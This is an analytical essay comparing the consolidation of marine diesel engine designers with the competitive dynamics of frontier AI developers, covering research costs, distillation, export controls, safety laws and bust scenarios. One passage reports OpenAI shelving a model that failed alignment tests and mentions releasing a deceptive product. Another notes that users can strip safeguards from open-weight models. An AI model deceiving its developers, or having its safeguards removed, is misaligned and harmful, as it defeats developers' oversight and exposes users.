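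A dominant design explains little of the fall in the number of producers of large marine diesels. When Sulzer switched to the uniflow layout in December 1981, five of the six departures since 1952 had already happened. Some of the convergence on uniflow was also a result of there being fewer producers, since MAN dropped its own layout after buying B&W.

The ceiling explanation fits even less well. The efficiency of these engines has changed little since the early 1980s, which should have given outsiders time to catch up, but none has established a rival range since then. An outsider's engine would have needed a record at sea as well as equal efficiency, and builders could license a proven design instead.

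Rising research costs are the explanation that fits best. Designers had to replace their models more and more often, and firms with a small market share could not afford this even while the gains were large. Nobody can calculate how far research productivity fell without records of what each firm spent.

### How fast AI methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. In their statistical model, a model's expected score on a test is

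*σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the test's difficulty, *α* how sharply scores rise with capability, and *σ* an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. On the paper's own scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year.

To separate better methods from larger training runs, they assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute and *b* the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but use the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

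exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

By the same figures, a year's progress of 0.55 without better methods would take exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times as much compute. Two years' progress would take about 700 times as much, and no company could keep up that growth for long.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, depending on which generation of Llama models they used.

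It also leaves out how much research the improvement took. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. Anthropic's spending on computing, most of it for research, has grown about fourfold a year. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year while research effort quadruples each year, research productivity in Bloom's sense halves every six months, compared with every 13 years in the wider economy.

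That comparison is rough. Anthropic started small, so its spending has probably grown faster than the whole field's, and efficiency gains may be speeding up too. Still, the leaders seem to need much more research each year to sustain their progress, as one would expect if gains were becoming more expensive. They have been able to pay for that research so far.

### The fall in pretraining loss

A more direct measure of progress is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The model gives each fragment of a text a probability based on the fragments before it, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct fragment a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60%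 would have a loss of 0.51.

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The losses were measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave to the correct fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

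This may be weaker evidence than it first appears that easy gains have not run out. The forum writer gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime.

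If the jump of 2026 includes two years of delayed progress, the average over the whole period is more informative. From late 2022 to November 2026, that average is about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. This explanation fits the timing well and makes a lasting sevenfold acceleration much less certain. Even so, the jump is evidence against exhaustion, because OpenAI evidently had many improvements left to make.

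The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

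Yet OpenAI's models improved greatly in those three years. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Pretraining loss does not measure this stage, as Kaplan notes.

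The gains therefore seem to come in waves. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* finds that each major breakthrough, from the image-recognition system AlexNet (2012) to large language models, made more new ideas possible, but that researchers then used them up faster than before. If this continues, a leader may pull ahead when a wave begins and lose ground as it ends.

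Reasoning models may be an example. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from the same advance in large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic about a year later, though many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents. If nostalgebraist is right, the advance gave OpenAI a temporary lead and then helped Anthropic overtake it.

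Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test called WeirdML, when reasoning models arrived. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

### Can small laboratories find the gains?

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training an equally good model for $73, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because of better hardware.

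In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of better methods separately. They trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

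Ho and colleagues' estimate for frontier models was much higher, at sixfold a year. The studies used different tests, and secret methods may account for some of the gap. Some methods may also work better in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining methods have improved faster at frontier scale than at small scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

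*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how a model design could help large training runs more than small ones. The design might save only 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller run might see so little benefit that it abandoned the design. Large companies would then find more of the gains and also benefit more from those that everyone knew about.

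Patel and Han think that new model designs mattered less for saving compute than for making very large training runs possible. Larger models can fail in new ways, for instance when training becomes unstable or memory runs out, and researchers have had to solve these problems one by one. Laboratories gain this knowledge, too, mainly by training large models. By contrast, everyone has benefited from better data, because public collections of text have improved.

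The American start-up Magic is a counterexample. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that cost about $0.5 million to train and predicted unseen text as well as the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every pretrained open-weight model that Magic compared it with. Magic achieved this through dozens of changes to the model, the training process and the data.

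Magic also found that many changes that improved tiny models did not help large ones, so it tested each change on three models whose training compute spanned a hundredfold range. It kept a change only if the trend suggested that the change would still help at larger scale. A small company can therefore do this work, but not with tiny experiments alone.

A good pretrained model is also only part of a frontier system. After brief reinforcement learning, Magic's largest model solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them and Anthropic's Claude 5.1 solved 98%. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Magic has shown that a small team can still find large gains, but it has not yet used them to produce a frontier model.

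### Has AI settled on one design?

Researchers were worried about a loss of variety in AI research before ChatGPT was released. Klinger and colleagues classified the topics of 110,000 AI papers and found that their diversity had stagnated, and by some measures declined, in the years before 2020. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, and a few very productive technology firms accounted for most of the difference. These firms concentrated on deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units and needs a lot of data and computing power.

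Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this to the 1980s, when American government funders grew frustrated with competing schools of AI research that could not agree on what counted as progress. The funders began to judge research by benchmarks, standard tests on which anyone could compare results. Deep learning later did best on these tests because it benefited most from more data and faster computers. Koch and Peterson argue that by 2021 the field had become a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. They credit benchmarks with much of AI's progress but think the tests discouraged people from exploring alternatives.

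Both histories end before the present competition between language models. Recent models have become similar in design. Most are transformers that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Many also use only a small part of the model to process each piece of text. By Magic's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 35 billion, out of a total of a trillion.

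Microsoft's team calls its development process a "hill-climbing machine" and considers the ability to keep improving more important than any one model. This resembles the change Abernathy and Utterback described, in which firms stop looking for a new kind of product and work on a reliable process. But carmakers used their processes to make the same car more cheaply, while Microsoft wants its process to produce a better model each time.

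If the transformer is AI's dominant design, the number of frontier developers should have begun to fall around 2020, soon after most laboratories adopted it. Instead, many more companies came close to the frontier. A standard design probably helped them, because they could read how it worked and hire people who had used it. So far, a change in design has displaced more AI developers than the adoption of a standard one. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral fell more than a year behind when reasoning models changed what a frontier model had to do.

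The present design may not last either. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reports that some researchers, including David Luan of Amazon, question the usual order of training steps. Others want models that keep learning after release. A successful alternative would give newcomers an opening only if the leaders' computing capacity and experience were less useful for it, just as old steelworks were less useful for minimill production.

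### Would a ceiling let newcomers in?

In January 2025, some observers thought the best models were approaching a limit. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been disappointed by their latest large training runs. Good training text was also becoming scarce. Leading models used about 15 trillion fragments of text out of an estimated 300 trillion in the world.

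Caputo reasoned that a limit on pretraining would lead to more producers. Leading companies that had reached the limit would need fewer chips for training, so chips would become cheaper and newcomers could reach the limit too. Researchers might leave the leading companies to start their own. Investors would no longer know which company would make the next breakthrough, so they would spread their money across more companies.

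But Caputo also saw that large companies could regain their advantage by using more compute to answer questions, having models generate new training data, or automating research.

Events have partly supported both sides of this argument. While OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely improving, many more developers came within a year of the frontier. But chips did not become plentiful, because the leaders used their computing capacity for other things, especially reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again in 2026. Companies had also kept using more text despite the shortage, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

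Some claims about a ceiling depended on misleading tests. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that research was yielding less, citing yearly gains on MMLU, a popular exam for AI models, that fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion a year. But a score cannot exceed 100%. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, equal steps in capability can raise a score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, so gains shrink as the test becomes too easy, even if the models are improving as fast as before.

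In March 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) made the related argument that pretraining gives no lasting advantage, because anyone can collect public text and the most important efficiency methods are in published papers. OpenAI also used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by doing more training afterwards. Grogan concluded that models were becoming a commodity, a product so similar from one seller to another that buyers mostly compare prices.

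Grogan's main evidence on cost is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 for a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure covers the final pretraining run of the model R1 was built from, but not the earlier research and experiments. It therefore reflects the cost of training a model with known methods more than the cost of developing those methods.

Customers have not treated the best models as interchangeable. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in early 2026, although competitors offered much cheaper models that were only months behind. Grogan's description fits older capabilities better. A company that needs only what last year's best model could do has many suppliers to choose from, and each year this is true for more tasks. This gives users more choice but does not increase the number of developers at the frontier.

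### If AI systems do the research

According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Whether this leaves fewer producers depends on who can use the AI systems and who can test the ideas those systems produce.

Small developers already benefit from other companies' models. Magic used another company's frontier model to reword documents for its tests, and it used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to write out solutions to mathematics problems. Patel and Han add that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in training data just by trying different collections and comparing the results. If such experiments stay useful at modest scale, followers could run them too.

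Larger computing budgets would nevertheless matter more than they do now. Today a company needs people to have ideas and computers to test them. With AI researchers, it can use computers for both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* writes the effective number of AI researchers as

*N* = *K* *C*^*γ*,

where *K* is the compute available to run them, *C* the model's capability, and *γ* how much a more capable model adds to research. The next table combines this with Greenblatt's model of software progress, which gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute one of 0.45. It assumes that the leader has four times the follower's compute for both purposes.

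| Who does the research | Leader's speed compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of people at both companies | 1.9 times |
| AI systems, with both companies using the same model | 4 times |
| AI systems, with the leader's private model making each one twice as productive | 5.9 times |

The example assumes that AI systems completely replace human researchers. Even when both companies have the same model, the leader's speed advantage more than doubles.

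Research can speed itself up only if better methods add to research capacity faster than ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the condition as *λE* > *β*, where *λ* and *β* are the same as in the earlier formula. *E* is the smaller of two rates: how fast better methods increase what the available compute can do, and how fast AI takes over tasks that only people can do now. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, more AI researchers help less.

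Having to test some methods at large scale could slow everyone down, including the leader. In Davidson's hypothetical example, new methods look 3.3 times as efficient in a training run three times larger than the previous year's, but only 2.5 times as efficient in a run of the same size. Estimates of past progress may therefore overstate what automated research could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before training runs have grown much.

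The faster easy gains run out, the less a leader's extra research puts it ahead. In the same model, *A*^*β* eventually grows in proportion to the total research done, after allowing for duplicated work. If the leader does four times as much research as the follower and neither copies the other, its methods end up 4^(1/*β*) times as efficient. That is 16 times if *β* is 0.5, four times if *β* is 1, and twice if *β* is 2.

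Automated research therefore seems more likely to reduce the number of producers than to increase it while computing capacity remains so unequal, especially if companies keep their best AI models for research to themselves. The effect would be weaker if ideas quickly became harder to find, or if companies kept selling their best models to everyone, including competitors.

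## Copying, government rules and financial failure as further causes

A follower can often copy part of the work, and high costs and harder research hold it back only on the part it has to do itself. Governments can also shut a developer out or slow a leader down, and a financial crash can close companies whose models are among the best. The argument from the diesel engine assumes that these forces are too weak to keep the number of producers up. Some of them could also reduce the number even if costs stopped rising.

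### Two ways to copy a model

A shipbuilder that licensed an engine design paid fees and royalties for drawings and training. The designer could choose its licensees, while an AI developer has much less control over who learns from its models.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives permission once, to everyone, though sometimes with conditions. If it later changes its mind, it cannot recall the copies and can only keep its next model to itself, as Meta did in 2026. PYMNTS summarises an earlier article in which Wheeler describes this as a familiar pattern, where large technology firms use openness to grow and then close their systems.

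Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It works even when the teacher's weights are secret. The copier sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains the student to give the same ones. If the teacher reveals the probability *p*ᵢ it gives to each possible next fragment of text, the student can learn from all of these probabilities by minimising

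−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the student's own probability for the same fragment. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Commercial services usually return only the text, which contains less information, so the student treats each answer as a worked example. The copier can also have the teacher mark the student's attempts. DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude this way in reinforcement learning, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

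Distillation is not illegal in itself, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

That is very little text by the standards of AI training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (fragments of text), they would total 32 billion, about 0.1% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would have cost $800,000. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pre-training, but it helps in the later stages, where a modest number of good solutions can teach a student model methods that the teacher's developer spent far more to find.

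### How much of the catching up is copying?

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

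The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations against each company, including that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies behind the advisory also say that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they don't accuse it of directing them.

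Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. TechRadar reports that the embassy had denied similar accusations in the spring and said that China takes intellectual property seriously. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as preparation for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. Some Americans are also uneasy about the accusations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without asking permission.

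People who accept that the copying happened still disagree about how much it helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), cites an American official who says Washington considers copying the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Just Security argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given copying campaign improved a model.

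The advisory is good evidence that the companies collected American outputs, but it cannot show how good their models would have been without them. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a developer with that much less research compute and an equal staff would progress only 47% as fast. This rough comparison suggests that Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind, but they have stayed about seven months behind on average.

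Something has therefore made up much of the difference, possibly distillation, published research, good engineering or smuggled chips. National totals also include computing unrelated to frontier models, so the real handicap may be smaller than the formula implies.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says distilled models may lose ground as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, far fewer developers will be near the frontier. In August 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba were two of the five developers within six months of the leader, and with DeepSeek and Z.ai they made up four of the ten within twelve months.

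Western laboratories also copy Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* says that they use Chinese models as teachers to train their own, and that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

Copying has probably increased the number of developers near the frontier so far, but it is less clear that it will continue to do so. Licences let more companies build engines, but they also let Götaverken and Fiat stop designing their own. Companies could similarly decide not to train their own models if a free one is only months behind the best. Sequoia believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese open-weight models somewhere, but this is weak evidence of that effect because few of them would otherwise have trained a frontier model.

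Copying also pays the original developer much less than licensing did. Doxford's licence fees helped pay for its next engines. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour, so $800,000 would have paid for about 11 minutes of computing. If the leading developers lose many of their customers to cheap copies, they will have less money and less reason to develop more advanced models.

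### Secrets leak, but other advantages last

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, accept that AI developers cannot keep entrants out by secrecy, yet still expect a few companies to dominate. Using a framework that the economist David Teece published in 1986, they ask whether an innovator can stop others from using its knowledge, and who controls the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to turn the knowledge into a product people will buy.

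Patents offer little protection, because Google's researchers published the basic design of the transformer and much of AI research may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better for a while, because engineers learn to choose training settings and fix failed runs largely through experience, and a company can hide its weights and data. But engineers change jobs, and files leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking researchers' requests for access to its Llama model, somebody posted the weights online. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants.

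Customers still adopted OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's closed models after the leak. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to the insulin market, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate two decades after important patents expired, and list six complementary assets that could protect AI leaders in the same way. The last column of the table gives a newcomer's options in 2026.

| Asset | Why it matters | How a newcomer can get it |
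|---|---|---|
| Computing | Developers need chips, networks and software for training | Rent it at current prices |
| Capacity to serve users | A model has to answer reliably, and popular apps bring it customers | Use cloud companies, though rivals own many of the apps |
| Safety and governance | Regulators and customers want tests and audits | Hire staff and build a record |
| Benchmarks | Buyers compare models by their scores | Use public or independent tests |
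| Private training data | Public text is not enough for many specialised tasks | Buy licences or generate data with another model |
| Feedback from users | Corrections and ratings can improve the model | Attract users first |

Newcomers can buy or rent most of these assets, so they have not been confined to making applications, though Azoulay and colleagues expected they would be. Moonshot, founded in 2023, and Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, both train their own models and have come within a year of the frontier. The prediction fits the very top of the field better, since only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set records on Epoch AI's index.

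Azoulay and colleagues thought that one large company might keep the field open by publishing its models for its own commercial reasons. They had Meta in mind, though they doubted this would last. Meta has since closed its best model, and Chinese companies now publish open models in its place.

The leading diesel engine designers had similar assets. After Diesel's patents expired, they were protected by their engines' record at sea and their network of licensees and repairers. AI buyers switch suppliers much faster than shipowners did, so a reputation protects an AI developer less.

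### Release rules and export controls

In June 2026 an American executive order created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says it is not a licensing system. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that, in practice, developers now need the government's approval.

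For 19 days, the withdrawal affected what Anthropic could sell, but not what it could build. At May's rate of sales, all of its products would bring in about $2.4 billion in that time, so it lost at most about that much in sales, and probably far less. A start-up with one model and a few months of cash might not survive such an order. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Unpredictable rules favour companies with large reserves and good contacts in Washington.

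A delay before release can also help followers by shortening the leader's head start in sales. If American developers have to wait 30 days and a Chinese competitor does not, a published lag of 93 days falls to 63. The leader can still use the unreleased model for its own research.

Official tests might even make entry easier. Azoulay and colleagues propose that a neutral public body test models and publish the results, because companies' own claims are hard to compare. A newcomer could then prove its model's quality without first winning famous customers. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register played a similar role in the diesel industry by inspecting ships and engines for insurers and owners. But their approval did not replace a record at sea. Richardsons Westgarth, for example, waited five years for a second order.

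Export controls on chips are a more direct barrier, since they deny Chinese developers equipment that American ones can buy, but so far they have failed to keep those developers out. The American government put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, yet the company came within a year of the frontier that year. Just Security describes several ways round the controls, including smuggling, renting chips abroad and carrying training data to data centres in South-East Asia. Distillation is another way, because it gives Chinese developers some of what American ones learned using the restricted chips.

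A Just Security article proposes that the US government next blacklist DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then bar American cloud companies from renting them training capacity, and finally impose full financial sanctions. If these measures worked, they would remove frontier developers more quickly than rising costs have. They could also lead China to spend more on its own chips and developers. The closest parallel in the diesel industry was a private restriction. Territorial licences prevented B&W from selling a ship to Russia in 1903, but the restriction lasted only as long as the patents.

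Companies' defences against distillation can also become a barrier. The Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The September advisory nevertheless recommends subtly altering answers for suspected distillers, which could also harm customers suspected by mistake.

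### Rules that exempt small companies

A safety rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Azoulay and colleagues cite research finding that the market for web services became more concentrated after the European Union's privacy law, GDPR, took effect. Strict AI safety rules could have the same result.

New York's RAISE Act is meant to avoid this by applying only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2027 they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already has a similar law. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

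Suppose complying with such a law costs $10 million a year. That would be half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million of sales, but only 2% of revenue for a firm at the exemption threshold and about 0.02% for Anthropic. The exemption therefore matters much more to start-ups than to firms already near the frontier. If each developer has fixed costs of $800 million a year, adding $10 million would reduce the number of firms the market can support by only about 0.6%.

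But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A young company can train a very capable model before it has many customers, and under these laws it would escape the strictest duties. California's law also has a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that. As training becomes more efficient, a compute threshold may cover fewer developers, even if their models are more capable.

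Copyright could have a larger effect. Azoulay and colleagues expect that if courts require developers to license the text they train on, only companies with enough money and lawyers will be able to assemble good collections of text.

### The proposals to limit the pace

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss to measure ability. Kaplan offered Anthropic's help but warned that companies could easily game this measure and would shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

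The writer Cory Doctorow had already attacked the idea of such a pact in September, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026). He argues that AI companies are trapped in a race because customers can switch chatbots very easily. As soon as one company pays for a better model, a rival releases another and takes its customers. An agreement to stop competing would end the race, but it would break antitrust law and leave the market to Chinese open models. In his view, talk of superintelligence gives governments a reason to permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out.

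His claim that the companies lose money on every new use is weak. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and its sales far exceeded that cost. His point about switching costs is much stronger, and those costs give incumbents good reason to want a truce.

The same point supports the safety case. If customers leave any company that falls behind, no company can slow down alone for long, even if it believes its next model is dangerous. Only a common limit would then give developers time to test their models and improve safeguards. Konwinski, who opposes concentration, agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

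Some evidence suggests that the concern is at least partly sincere. In September OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales. But a company also has commercial reasons not to release a deceptive product, so the decision doesn't prove that safety alone explains the proposal. Konwinski's objection applies even if the motives are good: progress in safety depends on outsiders finding mistakes, and they can't do that if a few companies decide who may work at the frontier.

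Whether a pact would reduce the number of producers depends on its terms. A pact that limited only the leaders would probably increase the number. Moonshot was 93 days behind the leaders in early December, so it would catch up if they paused for about three months and it kept its pace. Developers a year behind would need the pause to last a year.

A limit on everyone could have the opposite effect, especially on developers of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so its developer may never be able to show that the safeguards are adequate. The limit would then leave only closed models at the frontier. A government could partly offset this by paying for independent tests and letting any developer apply on equal terms, but users could still remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

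Designers of ship engines never agreed to limit their progress. The nearest counterpart to such an agreement is the international limit on nitrogen oxide emissions in the late 1990s, which held back fuel economy for all three designers but didn't drive any of them out of the market. The proposed 1989 merger is a closer parallel to the antitrust question, since MAN and Sulzer asked a minister to allow it in the public interest and he refused.

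### What busts did to the railways

American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the country's output, according to Fortune (2026). Railway companies borrowed heavily to build new lines. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many of the companies went bankrupt and caused a major New York bank to fail, which led to the panic of 1873, according to EconoFact.

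Wheeler fears that, unless regulators act first, an AI bust would let the dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways. A crash forces weak companies to sell when few others have cash, so the strongest can buy staff, equipment and customers cheaply. The AI Now Institute adds that large technology companies can afford short-term losses while they look for profitable uses of AI.

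In August 2026 the MIT researcher Christian Catalini drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. The panic of 1893 pushed more than 100 railway companies into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a bankrupt firm. But the tracks remained, and other businesses used them. Catalini cites estimates that in 1890 the railways earned their owners 3.5% a year while returning 48% to society. Sears, a retailer that sent catalogue orders by rail, increased its sales from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Catalini expects a similar outcome for AI, with many competing models and most of the value going to companies that own scarce data, equipment or customer relationships.

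The history of the railways supports Wheeler on the number of producers. Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage by the early 1900s. If the seven were equal in size, they would add only about 635 points to a national concentration index. That figure understates their power, because a farmer could use only nearby lines.

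Access to money sometimes mattered more than skill at running trains in deciding who bought other railways. The banker J. P. Morgan's syndicate, for example, combined bankrupt lines to form the Southern Railway. Regulators also acted late, as Wheeler warns. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but it took nearly two decades to become effective.

Catalini's evidence is mostly about who gained from the railways, and he is right about that. But users can gain more widely even as the number of producers falls. In his own example, the car industry, more than 700 firms entered and only a few remained by 1941. Kshirsagar finds that a few owners took over the electricity networks after 1932 and the telecommunications networks after 2000, while customers continued to benefit from them.

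An AI bust would bring in new developers only if it left behind something they could use. Railway track lasted about 40 years, but Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years and expects two-year-old chips to be nearly worthless after a crash. Track laid just before a two-year slump would have 95% of its life left at the end, while a new chip with a three-year life would have a third.

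One to three years seems too pessimistic. Anthropic still pays a very high rent for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which opened in 2024. That rent reflects a shortage of computing, though, and a bust would end the shortage. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and published weights would still be free to download. A newcomer could use all of these, but it would need money for research just after investors had lost a great deal.

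The economist Brad DeLong thinks the outcome depends on how companies finance the AI boom. If they rely mainly on shares, a crash would resemble the one in 2000 and leave cheap computing for laboratories, factories and universities. Debt is more dangerous, because lenders can force a company to sell its assets. Anthropic's heavy borrowing suggests that companies no longer finance the boom with shares and profits alone.

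A bust could also shrink the market faster than companies could cut their costs. In the simple entry formula, halving the market with fixed costs unchanged reduces the number of firms it can support by 29%, from five to about 3.5. The fall in the number of firms would last only if the teams broke up. Meta recovered from falling behind because its other businesses kept paying for research, but a bankrupt start-up would have no such support.

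The financial failure of B&W's owner led to B&W's sale to MAN, which left one fewer designer of diesel engines. Sulzer's engine business stayed separate from MAN because shipbuilders bought it instead. The buyer would matter as much in AI. If Google bought a failed frontier developer, it would probably merge the research teams, leaving one fewer developer. Microsoft, which had fallen more than a year behind, would have more reason to keep the new team working on its own models.
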